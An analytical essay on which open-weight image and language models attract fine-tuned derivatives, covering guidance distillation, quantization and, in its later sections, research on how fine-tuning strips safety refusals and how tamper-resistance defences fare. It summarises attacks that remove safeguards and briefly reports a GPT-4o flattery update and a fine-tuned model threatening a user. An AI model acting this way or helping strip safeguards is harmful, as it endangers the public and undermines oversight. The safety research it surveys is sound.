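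Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022 and became a standard base for adapters. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 a month later, but many hobbyists kept using the older model. The two licences were nearly the same, and one version of the new model made pictures the same size as version 1.5's, so neither licensing nor hardware explains much of this preference. For the new model, Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data and switched to a different text encoder. Users complained that it drew people badly and no longer recognised the names of many artists.

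These changes made the model less useful as released and also harder to fine-tune. Adapters for version 1.5 did not work on version 2, so anyone who switched had to retrain them. Someone who wanted realistic bodies had to train version 2 to produce what version 1.5 already could. The two versions therefore differed in fine-tunability, much as Llama and Qwen do in mathematics. But we can't tell from the history how much of the loss came from harder fine-tuning and how much from worse pictures.

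Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released in June 2024, had about two billion parameters, few enough for a hobbyist's graphics card. Users found it often drew badly distorted human bodies. Its first licence also required payment for commercial use, and Civitai, a popular website for sharing image adapters, temporarily banned models made from it because the terms were unclear. Stability AI changed the licence within weeks. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *stable-diffusion-3-medium*, organisations with annual revenue below $1 million can now use it for free. A few months after the launch, Stability AI admitted in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* that the release had not fully met the company's standards or its users' expectations.

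The model may have been hard to train as well. Its successor, Stable Diffusion 3.5, was the company's first release with query-key normalization, which makes training more stable, according to VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 debuts as Stability AI aims to improve open models*. So version 3 Medium lacked a feature that its developer later considered useful for fine-tuning. But its reputation for poor quality or the early problems with its licence could also have put developers off before they tried to train it.

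Hugging Face has two repositories for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which hold the weights in different file formats. In June 2026 one had 70 adapters and 8 full fine-tunes. The other, which Stability AI publishes for Diffusers, a software library for image generators, had 338 adapters and 78 fine-tunes. The total of 494 derivatives excludes quantized copies and anything published only on Civitai.

### Why guidance distillation should have hurt FLUX.1-dev

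In August 2024, two months after the release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a new company called Black Forest Labs released the FLUX.1 image generators. Its staff included former core members of Stability AI, according to *Out of the Black Forest*. The company kept the weights of the best version, FLUX.1 pro, private. It published the weights of FLUX.1-dev, which it made from pro by guidance distillation, and of FLUX.1 schnell, a faster model made from dev, according to *Black Forest Labs FLUX.1*.

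At each step, an ordinary image generator makes two predictions of how to change the noisy picture, one that takes the prompt into account (*c*) and one that ignores it (*u*). The software then exaggerates the difference between them:

prediction = *u* + *s*(*c* − *u*)

The number *s* is the guidance scale. Suppose *u* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.3 at one point in the picture. If *s* is 1, the result is 0.3, the same as the prediction with the prompt. If *s* is 3.5, the result is 0.2 + 3.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Pictures made with the higher value follow the prompt more closely, but the network has to run twice for every step.

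Guidance distillation removes the second run. The developers give a new network the noisy picture, the prompt and the value of *s*, and train it to match the original network's exaggerated result. The new network learns to produce 0.55 directly.

This should cause trouble for anyone who wants to fine-tune the model. Hobbyists train on ordinary pictures, which teach a network to make the plain prediction, 0.3 in the example. If they train FLUX.1-dev with *s* set to 3.5, each training step pulls its output from 0.55 towards 0.3, and the model gradually loses the guidance that distillation built in. Users of older generators also rely on negative prompts, which list things to keep out of a picture. Distilled guidance does not support them, as another user explained to stduhpf in *Confused about the need for CFG*.

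A simple way around the training problem is to train with *s* set to 1. The formula then gives the plain prediction, so ordinary pictures no longer conflict with what the distilled network has learned. The discussion *Guidance Scale for Flux LoRA* quotes kohya-ss, who writes widely used training software, advising on 29 August 2024 that a model trained at 1 should need a scale of about 3.5 to generate pictures. This works because an adapter changes weights that the network uses at every value of *s*, so a face learned at 1 also appears at 3.5.

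Some users tried to undo the distillation instead. PromptLayer's *flux-dev-de-distill* describes a model whose developer, nyanko7, used 150,000 images from the photography site Unsplash to rebuild the ordinary two-run guidance. In the discussion *why lora preview images looks very different during training process*, one person who trained an adapter on a model of this kind reported terrible pictures at first, although the same adapter worked normally on the original distilled model. The user concluded that the modified model needed different software settings to generate pictures.

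### Why FLUX.1-dev won anyway

In October 2024, less than three months after its release, FLUX.1-dev had 6,168 adapters and 214 full fine-tunes on its Black Forest Labs page. That was about 13 times the total for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which had much longer to collect derivatives. When Laufer and colleagues counted in 2025, FLUX.1-dev had more direct derivatives than any other model on Hugging Face.

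Neither the licence nor the hardware cost can explain this success. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]* describes a model with 12 billion parameters, six times as many as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Users must accept a non-commercial licence before they can download it, and the same licence covers any adapter they train. But the company allows them to use the pictures commercially, which may be all that many hobbyists need. FLUX.1 schnell has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, yet developers made more derivatives of dev.

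Quality is the most likely reason. *Out of the Black Forest* reported that the FLUX.1 models scored well in head-to-head comparisons with the leading image generators. Even schnell, the fastest of them, ranked fifth, just behind Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Large. A hobbyist who wants a good portrait of a particular person will start with a model that already draws people well.

The independent developer ostris soon offered Flex.1, a model with the opposite strengths. In *Flex.1 alpha*, ostris calls it "designed to be fine tunable" and says that FLUX.1-dev trains best at a guidance of 1, while Flex.1 trains best with that setting bypassed. Training software supported Flex.1 from its first day. The table compares its derivatives with those of the better-known models.

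| Model | Parameters | Licence | Expected ease of training | Adapters | Fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (October 2024) | 12 billion | Non-commercial | Hard, because of distillation | 6,168 | 214 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (both repositories) | 2 billion | Free below $1 million revenue | Uncertain | 408 | 86 |
| Flex.1 alpha (April 2025) | 8 billion | Apache 2.0 | Easy, by design | 8 | 4 |

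Flex.1 had a better licence, fewer parameters and simpler training than FLUX.1-dev, but hardly anyone published a derivative of it. It was an early version from one person, and most hobbyists had probably never heard of it. The comparison suggests that ease of training cannot make up for a lack of reputation, though ease may still matter between equally well-known models.

The distillation may have affected which derivatives people made. Full fine-tunes were 3 per cent of FLUX.1-dev derivatives, compared with 17 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. An adapter that adds one face changes the model only a little, whereas a full fine-tune on thousands of pictures is more likely to damage the built-in guidance. But training all 12 billion of FLUX.1-dev's parameters also takes far more memory than training Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's 2 billion, which would produce the same pattern.

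FLUX.1-dev is therefore a counterexample to a simple version of the fourth link, in which any obstacle to modification deprives a model of descendants. It is a weaker counterexample than its reputation suggests, because the obstacle was small for adapter-makers, who had a working method within a month. A model that nobody could train after a month of trying might have done much worse, whatever its quality.

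### Many downloads, few derivatives: gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, in late summer 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It published only the versions it had trained to follow instructions and to reason before answering, and kept the pretrained-only versions private. So a developer who wants a model without OpenAI's style of answering has to train that style away.

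By 23 May 2026 gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million downloads, nearly twice as many as any other language model with 10 to 50 billion parameters on Lambert and Brand's list. gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million, six times as many as its closest competitor with 100 to 250 billion parameters. Lambert and Brand also divide each model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size, counted the same number of days after release. On this measure gpt-oss-120b scored about 19 after a week and 20 after six months, so interest in it did not fade as it usually does after a release.

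OpenAI's share of new derivatives is less impressive, probably below 5 per cent in February 2026. Lambert and Brand do not give a separate figure for OpenAI, so this is an estimate from their other figures. That month, 70 per cent of new derivatives had a Chinese base model and 4 per cent a European one, which leaves about 26 per cent for American models. Llama had 11 per cent, leaving about 15 per cent for Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM and the rest. Google's Gemma models usually had about 10 per cent in this period.

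That is low for such popular models, but OpenAI had only two of them. Qwen's 69 per cent that month averages about 0.25 per cent for each of the 271 Qwen base models in the Hugging Face table of derivatives. OpenAI's two models would average twice that with only 1 per cent of new derivatives. The comparison is crude, since most of the 271 are old or have few derivatives, but gpt-oss may have respectable fitness per model.

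Even if gpt-oss turns out to have few derivatives for its popularity, the missing pretrained-only versions are only one possible cause. Both models have more than ten billion parameters, and most developers who train models use smaller ones. Each model uses only some of its parameters for any one token, which complicates training. OpenAI also did the final training with most of the weights rounded to about four bits each, so that the smaller model fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who wants to train all the weights must first convert them to a higher precision, and then needs several times as much memory.

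People do download pretrained-only versions. For six models, both the pretrained-only and the instruction-trained version were among the ten most downloaded of their size in Lambert and Brand's list.

| Model | Pretrained-only (million downloads) | Instruction-trained (million downloads) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.4 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.4 | 6.1 |
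| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 20.6 | 3.9 |

Few people want a pretrained-only model for chatting, so many of the downloads in the middle column probably come from researchers and fine-tuners. Automated software accounts for others, since it is hard to believe that five times as many people wanted the pretrained-only version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama as wanted the chat version. The list leaves out every model whose pretrained-only version was unpopular, which makes the two columns look closer than they would for a typical model.

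Many fine-tuners don't need the pretrained-only version. ReqBrain, for example, did better with an instruction-trained model. OpenAI's decision mainly affects people who want to completely replace the model's style, and there may be too few of them to change its number of derivatives much.

### Releases designed for people who modify models

Laboratories' choices can also be evidence of selection. If laboratories believe fine-tunability attracts developers, they should be willing to give something up for it.

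Stability AI wrote that it had "prioritized customizability" in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and had added query-key normalization for this purpose. Each piece of the picture or prompt has two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and the model multiplies queries by keys to determine which pieces influence each other. If training doubles the size of both, the result becomes four times as large, and a few pieces can outweigh all the others. Query-key normalization rescales both lists to a standard size before multiplying, so the result depends mainly on their pattern and training is less likely to become unstable.

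Stability AI says it accepted some loss of image quality in return. The same prompt can produce very different pictures, and vague prompts give less predictable and sometimes less attractive results. The company says the variety is deliberate, because it preserves a wider range of knowledge and styles for others to build on. Stronger weight decay can involve a similar tradeoff in language models.

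Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large also had fewer parameters (8.1 billion) than FLUX.1-dev and a licence that allowed small businesses to use it commercially. Yet FLUX.1-dev, released less than three months earlier, kept its lead. Either developers did not value the extra adaptability enough to switch, or the difference in adaptability was smaller than the company claimed. The company's announcement contains no measurements of fine-tuning.

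Black Forest Labs served fine-tuners with separate models, without making its finished ones worse. In early 2026 it released four small image generators called FLUX.2 klein. Two are distilled to make a picture in very few steps. The other two, called Base, are the versions from before distillation, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* recommends them for fine-tuning and adapters because they are more flexible and produce more varied pictures. The smaller Base model, which Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* describes as trained "without step or guidance distillation", has an Apache 2.0 licence and needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory.

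In October 2026 the company did the same with a newer model. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes one version for fast generation and another "built for fine-tuning", with support for adapter training from the first day. The fine-tuning version is slower. The table shows how long each version takes to make one picture, using figures from Black Forest Labs' product page for the larger klein model and NVIDIA's measurements for FLUX 3.

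| Model | Hardware | Distilled | Undistilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein, 9 billion parameters | GB200 (data centre) | about 0.5 seconds | about 6 seconds |
| FLUX.2 klein, 9 billion parameters | RTX 5090 (home computer) | about 2 seconds | about 35 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | GB300 (data centre) | 0.55 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

Users who never train a model can ignore the slow version, so the company loses almost nothing by offering it. The company also has a commercial reason to offer it, because it sells customisation to business clients. However, the undistilled versions have not replaced the older favourite, FLUX.1-dev. In one month in the summer of 2026, the 4-billion-parameter Base model had about 229,000 downloads, while FLUX.1-dev, then two years old, still had about 620,000.

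Black Forest Labs has also tried to make fine-tuning unnecessary. FLUX.2 dev, a guidance-distilled model with 32 billion parameters, can copy a character, object or style from reference pictures. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, an unmodified copy that people can download without accepting the terms first, repeats the company's promise of "No need for finetuning". If reference pictures work well enough, hobbyists no longer need to train an adapter for a single face, and an older model's large family of adapters partly reflects what it couldn't do without them.

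Some language model developers have also published early versions. In January 2026 the American company Arcee AI released its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large together with TrueBase, a checkpoint saved after 10 trillion of the 17 trillion pretraining tokens, before Arcee added any instruction data or began to lower the learning rate. Laboratories now often mix examples of instructions and answers into pretraining, so even a pretrained-only model may already behave somewhat like an assistant. TrueBase is less capable than the finished model, but because Arcee published both, it did not have to weaken one to provide the other. Few people can afford to train 400 billion parameters, so TrueBase will probably have few derivatives however good it is.

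The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the OLMo models, went further with Olmo 3 in November 2025. It published the data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Developers can therefore start from a checkpoint saved before mid-training, or from one saved after instruction training but before reinforcement learning. Publishing checkpoints does not change the finished model, so any difference in quality between Olmo 3 and Qwen must have other causes.

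Few people have taken up the offer so far. The institute's models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. By May, gpt-oss-20b alone had more than four times as many. Downloads are a poor measure of a model that people mostly want to study and modify, but nothing suggests that the most modifiable family has become a popular base for fine-tuning.

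These releases are better evidence that laboratories want to attract fine-tuners than that fine-tuners have changed how laboratories train. Black Forest Labs, Arcee and the Allen Institute mostly published versions that their usual training had already produced. Of these laboratories, only Stability AI, by its own account, altered a model's design and accepted less polished pictures to make the model easier to modify. Changes of that kind can accumulate across releases, whereas publishing an extra version leaves the training process unchanged.

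### Quantization rewards models that survive rounding

Far more people run open-weight models than train them, and those who run them at home usually use quantized copies. Unlike fine-tuners, they appear to want the model's behaviour to stay the same when its weights change.

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a grid. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits, the grid has 256 values about 0.008 apart, and a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.297. With 4 bits, it has 16 values 0.125 apart, so the same weight becomes 0.25 and the largest possible error is 16 times as large. Practical methods reduce the error by giving each small block of weights its own grid, but every weight still changes slightly, in a direction unrelated to any task. These changes are much like the random noise that Springer and colleagues added to their models.

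Compression saves a lot of memory. FLUX 3 Image Klein takes up 11.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 5.6 at 8 bits, and Black Forest Labs says that one compressed version runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. For FLUX.2 klein, the company claims that a 4-bit version needs up to 55 per cent less memory and runs up to 2.7 times as fast. It also claims that this version has the same capabilities, but gives no test results to support that.

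Users sometimes prefer a compressed copy of a model to the full-precision version. On Lambert and Brand's list of the most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters, the 8-bit version of GLM-5, a Chinese model, is seventh with 7.9 million downloads, while the full-precision version isn't in the top ten. The tens of thousands of converted copies of Qwen models on Hugging Face also suggest demand for compressed models. A model that produced nonsense when compressed would be useless to these users, however well it worked at full precision.

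In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) pretrained more than 465 models and measured how much worse each became after quantization. The models were much smaller than those people now use, with at most 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens of training text. The damage grew with the amount of pretraining text, shrank with the size of the model, and fell exponentially as the number of bits increased. At low precision, a model could therefore reach a point where more pretraining improved the original but made the quantized copy worse. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar pattern later in 2024. Across more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, models with less training lost less performance at low precision.

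Springer and colleagues' later results on random noise and fine-tuning fit the same pattern. A laboratory that pretrains a small model for a very long time to improve its public test scores may therefore make it harder for others to compress and fine-tune.

Fine-tuning on consumer hardware often depends directly on quantization. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) describes training an adapter with less than about 10 gigabytes of graphics memory using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original weights at low precision. FLUX.1-dev's 12 billion parameters would need 24 gigabytes at 16 bits but 6 at 4 bits. Hobbyists can't train a model this way if rounding its weights breaks it, so a model's resistance to rounding also affects how many derivatives it can have.

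Neither of these effects proves that users select for resistance to rounding, since they may choose a model for its fame and accept whatever compression does to it. To find out, researchers would have to compress several similar models in the same way, measure what each lost, and check whether the ones that lost least were used more in compressed form. Many users would notice a large loss, such as when a quantized model repeats itself or makes arithmetic mistakes, but small losses are as hard to detect as small differences in fine-tunability.

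Laboratories have begun to build in the resistance themselves. In April 2025 Google released versions of Gemma 3 that it had trained further with simulated 4-bit rounding, and reported that this cut the rise in perplexity caused by rounding by 54 per cent. OpenAI's low-precision training of gpt-oss serves the same purpose. In both cases the model learns weights that work well after rounding to a particular grid. Fine-tuning moves the weights away from those values, so a developer who modifies such a model may have to simulate the rounding again during training or lose more quality when compressing the result.

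## Do adaptable models also lose their built-in values more easily?

Google and OpenAI have trained models to keep their behaviour when users round the weights, but it is much harder to make a model keep a particular behaviour when users fine-tune it. If a hospital can easily teach a model to write discharge letters, somebody may also be able to strip out the model's refusals, or the hospital may weaken them by accident.

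Researchers usually test this by giving a model harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and counting how many it answers. The results are therefore better evidence about refusals than about values such as honesty.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could damage a model's safety training even when the developer did not intend it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their work and several later studies for the finding that 100 harmless examples can severely damage safety training. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen out harmful examples, but that screen is not designed to stop harmless ones.

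Other researchers have found the same effect in many settings. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after training on school arithmetic, film reviews or computer code. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. If so, a model that retains old abilities well should also keep refusing harmful requests.

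Developers may not notice when a model loses its built-in values. *SPQR* (2025) reports that image generators often regained harmful behaviour after harmless fine-tuning, while their image quality held steady or improved. A developer who checks only image quality will think the training succeeded. Choosing models that retain their abilities after fine-tuning therefore protects the abilities that developers test, and many developers never test refusals.

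Counting refusals can also miss part of the damage from fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the closed model GPT-4o-mini still refused most harmful requests after fine-tuning, but some of the answers it did give became more toxic. One version, trained on a general collection of instructions, threatened to kill a user for voting, which the original model had not done.

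### Do better learners lose more?

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured how fine-tuning changed both the capability and the safety of models. They trained LoRA adapters for four instruction-trained models on five harmless datasets, with four settings for each and five passes through the data. They then gave every version 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard, Meta's model for recognising unsafe content, to judge the answers.

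The table shows results for two tasks that require written reasoning: the arithmetic test GSM8K and a set of science questions. Each row uses the adapter that learned the task best.

| Task | Model | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7 | 35.8 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
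| Arithmetic | Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 72.8 | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 44.4 | 76.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-1B | 26.1 | 55.4 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.1 | 74.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Science | Qwen3-4B | 29.5 | 75.3 | 27.0 | 14.2 |
| Science | Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 77.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 |

The models that learned the most from fine-tuning were not the ones that lost the most refusals. Qwen3-8B gained 54 percentage points in science, and its share of harmful answers fell slightly. Llama-3.2-1B gained 29 points and became a little more harmful. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and some of the gains may come from learning the expected answer format. But if adaptability and loss of refusals were closely linked, Qwen3-8B should have been among the worst affected.

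Harmful answers also varied with the length of training. They generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then less common again, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not explain why. A developer who stops early to save money might publish the least safe version.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports instead that harmful answers kept increasing as training went on. With harmful training data, Llama-3.1-8B went from complying with 1.5 per cent of harmful requests to complying with nearly all of them. The increase was much smaller with mathematics and code.

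Differences in measurement could explain some of this disagreement. After arithmetic training, Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Models trained to answer with a single letter often answered harmful requests the same way, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. This error probably inflated the 49 per cent harmfulness rate of Qwen3-4B after training on multiple-choice science questions. Some reported losses of safety may therefore be losses of coherence.

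Almost every model, however, fails to resist deliberate removal of its built-in values. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including harmless fine-tuning, and tuned each attack to the model. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it met a harmful request. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

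Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 after attacks in each of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Larger models did no better in a smaller set of tests. Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 after one form of hostile fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version.

Qwen and Llama responded very differently to reinforcement learning on mathematics, but their refusals were about equally easy to remove. Choosing the more adaptable family therefore seems to help an attacker little, mainly because removing refusals already takes so little effort. Differences between base models would not matter much unless a laboratory made a model far more resistant to losing its refusals than any of these.

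### Can developers add a skill without removing a refusal?

Refusals may be fragile because safety training changes a model only superficially. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. A model trained to refuse questions about poisons still has its knowledge of poisons, and later training can quickly make that knowledge accessible again.

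Training a model in new skills may disturb its built-in values. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) suggests that the skills and values are not fully separate, because the weight changes that make a model more useful tend to point partly in the same direction as those that make it more harmful.

The more a useful change to a model overlaps with a harmful one, the more of the useful change a developer loses by removing the harm. Suppose the best small step towards better legal drafting has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the step that most increases harmful answers. Each unit of movement towards better drafting also moves the model 0.3 units towards harm. If the developer subtracts the harmful part, 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent, of the improvement in drafting remains. If the similarity is 0.8, only 36 per cent remains.

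SafeLoRA, a method that Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, works on a similar principle. It compares the pretrained version of a model with the instruction-trained one and treats the difference between their weights as the direction of safety training. After the developer trains an adapter, SafeLoRA checks each of the adapter's changes against that direction and adjusts those that depart too far from it. This takes no extra training or data.

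Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA, again choosing the most accurate adapter for each model. On arithmetic, SafeLoRA cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers from 6.9 to 3.2 per cent and lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B became both safer and more accurate. On science, however, Llama-3.2-1B lost 8 points of accuracy, and Qwen3-8B became both less safe and less accurate. Developers can thus often teach a model a skill and preserve its refusals with little loss of accuracy, but they can't count on this for a particular model and task.

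SafeLoRA also needs the pretrained-only weights. OpenAI kept those private for gpt-oss, so developers cannot use the method to preserve that model's refusals. Publishing pretrained-only weights can help people keep a laboratory's safety training, although it is usually seen as helping those who want to remove it.

A simpler approach is to mix safety examples into the training data. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves, within a theoretical model of fine-tuning, that this limits the loss of safety. It also analyses keeping the weights close to their original values, which limits how much the model can adapt to the new task. Several such methods delayed the loss of refusals in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, but none prevented it when training went on long enough.

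A laboratory could instead strengthen the safety training before release. *LoX* (2025) proposes exaggerating the part of the weight change that matters most for safety. If *W* stands for the pretrained-only weights and Δ*W* for what safety training changed, the released weights become

*W* + Δ*W* + *α* Proj*ₖ*(Δ*W*)

Here Proj*ₖ* keeps only the *k* strongest directions of the change, with *k* just large enough to reproduce the model's safety. With *α* = 0.5, the model has moved one and a half times as far in those directions as safety training moved it, so later fine-tuning must move it further to undo the change.

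Methods that act during or after fine-tuning can help a hospital keep its model's refusals, but they don't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals, because that person won't use those methods. Hossain and colleagues point out that, for open-weight models, only protections in the released weights still apply once somebody else controls the training.

### The cost of built-in resistance

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a safety training method that repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that the attack makes less progress. They published a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected this way, which Hossain and colleagues later tested.

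The protection helped a little, lowering the worst score after an attack from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.76. But even before any attack, the protected model answered only about 18 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, against 45 per cent for the original. About 8 of the 27 lost points came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. A law firm that built on this model would start with a much less capable assistant, and a determined attacker could still overcome the protection.

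Other defences performed no better against strong attacks. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models to between 7 and 9 per cent, yet average harmfulness after attacks was still 0.70 or higher. Four other defences barely changed that average in the instruction-trained Llama model or in Qwen3-8B.

Some defences worked against weaker attacks. When only a small share of the training examples was harmful, a carefully tuned version of Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence, CRL, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct some protection against accidents, lowering its average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 with no measurable loss on MMLU-Pro. It may therefore be practical to protect models against careless fine-tuning, though not against determined attackers.

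MMLU-Pro measures what a protected model can do before further training, not how well it learns a new task. To measure how much the protection hinders ordinary fine-tuning, researchers would have to train the protected and unprotected versions on the same harmless task, then compare their accuracy and the amount of training each needed.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples or more, but independent testers usually overcome the best defences within several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

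### Leaving out the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the problem during pretraining. If a model never learns something at that stage, later training must teach it from scratch rather than uncover it. They removed documents about biology that might help someone make a biological weapon, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

The filter first searched every document for words on a list. More than 90 per cent of the documents contained too few of these words to cause concern and went straight into the training set. One version of the filter discarded the rest. In another, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

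The team tested the models on a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered model, but matched it on general knowledge outside biology, physical common sense and reading comprehension.

The team then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers covering the missing knowledge. Filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best protections added after pretraining. They also still lacked the knowledge after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading protection added after pretraining.

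This result shows that a model can resist one kind of change without a measurable loss of general ability. The effect on ordinary adaptation is less certain. The Wikipedia experiment tested whether the missing knowledge came back, but did not compare how quickly the filtered and unfiltered models learned the new material. There is no obvious reason why filtered models would learn unrelated work, such as legal drafting, more slowly, but a direct comparison would be easy to make.

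Researchers in neighbouring fields would probably notice a difference. The team's attack used ordinary scientific papers, and a vaccine laboratory that fine-tuned a model on similar papers for good reasons would meet the same resistance as an attacker. The protection deliberately makes the model hard to teach about the filtered subject, so it affects everyone who works on that subject. The team also chose to remove too much rather than too little, and it expects better filters to reduce the excess.

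A more serious limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still answer questions about a dangerous subject if the user supplies a text that contains the answer. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood both hostile fine-tuning and supplied documents.

The other limit matters more for values. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content were not consistently harder to attack by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect that being rude or compliant takes no specialised knowledge, so a model can still learn the behaviour from very little data after the bad examples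 are removed. A laboratory can therefore keep some virology knowledge out of a model, but it does not yet have a comparable way to make the model's refusals or politeness survive fine-tuning.

### Who pays for resistance and who benefits

Tamper resistance mostly benefits people who never use the model, such as those who would otherwise be victims of fraud or poisoning. The laboratory pays for the research and extra training, and may lose users if the model becomes less capable. Developers in affected fields get weaker results.

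Suppose misuse of a new model would cause harm worth 100, of which 5 would fall on the laboratory through lawsuits and lost reputation. Tamper resistance would prevent 40 per cent of the harm and cost the laboratory 10 in lost users and extra work. Society as a whole would gain 40 for a cost of 10, but the laboratory would save only 2, so if it considers only its own interests, it will release the model without protection.

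The benefit of protection shrinks further if a rival publishes a similar model without it, because an attacker can use that one, while the drawbacks for the laboratory stay the same. Protection is therefore much more useful if all the leading laboratories adopt it, but any one of them can gain users by leaving it out. That incentive would exist even if no developer cared about fine-tunability, provided that protection made models less capable.

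A model that resisted attempts to remove its safeguards would probably lose few users directly, because only a small share of published derivatives are made for that purpose. Casper and colleagues put the number of text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards in the thousands. Even 10,000 would be 2.4 per cent of the derivatives in the Hugging Face table of 20 leading organisations. Many more people may remove refusals privately. But if the public figures are a fair guide, a resistant model would lose far more derivatives by being worse at ordinary tasks than by keeping its safeguards.

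Laboratories do have some reasons to add protections. They cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release. When an update to the closed model GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively in April 2025, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, because it cannot delete other people's copies. Filtering also needs so little computation that a laboratory might do it to protect its reputation, at least where the filtered subject matters little to most of its users.

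OpenAI came closest to testing this with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. OpenAI had also filtered the pretraining data, but Wallace and colleagues found the filtering ineffective. So neither the popularity of gpt-oss, whose larger version had more than three million downloads a month, nor its modest share of derivatives is evidence of whether users accept or avoid resistant models.

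No widely used open-weight model has been shown to resist determined fine-tuning, so there is no derivative count to compare with those of unprotected rivals. The existing resistant models are research models, and their derivative counts would be weak evidence. O'Brien and colleagues stopped pretraining once their models were good enough for the experiment, and the models are weaker than others of the same size. Developers would have passed them over even without the data filtering. A useful test would require a laboratory to release a competitive model in filtered and unfiltered versions, but releasing the unfiltered version would defeat the purpose of the filter.

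### Customers who want a model to stay the same

Some companies would have their own reasons to want a model that keeps its built-in values through fine-tuning. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its product information does not want the model to start giving illegal advice as a side effect. If the bank builds on a version that another developer has already fine-tuned, it also needs to know how that training affected the model's safety.

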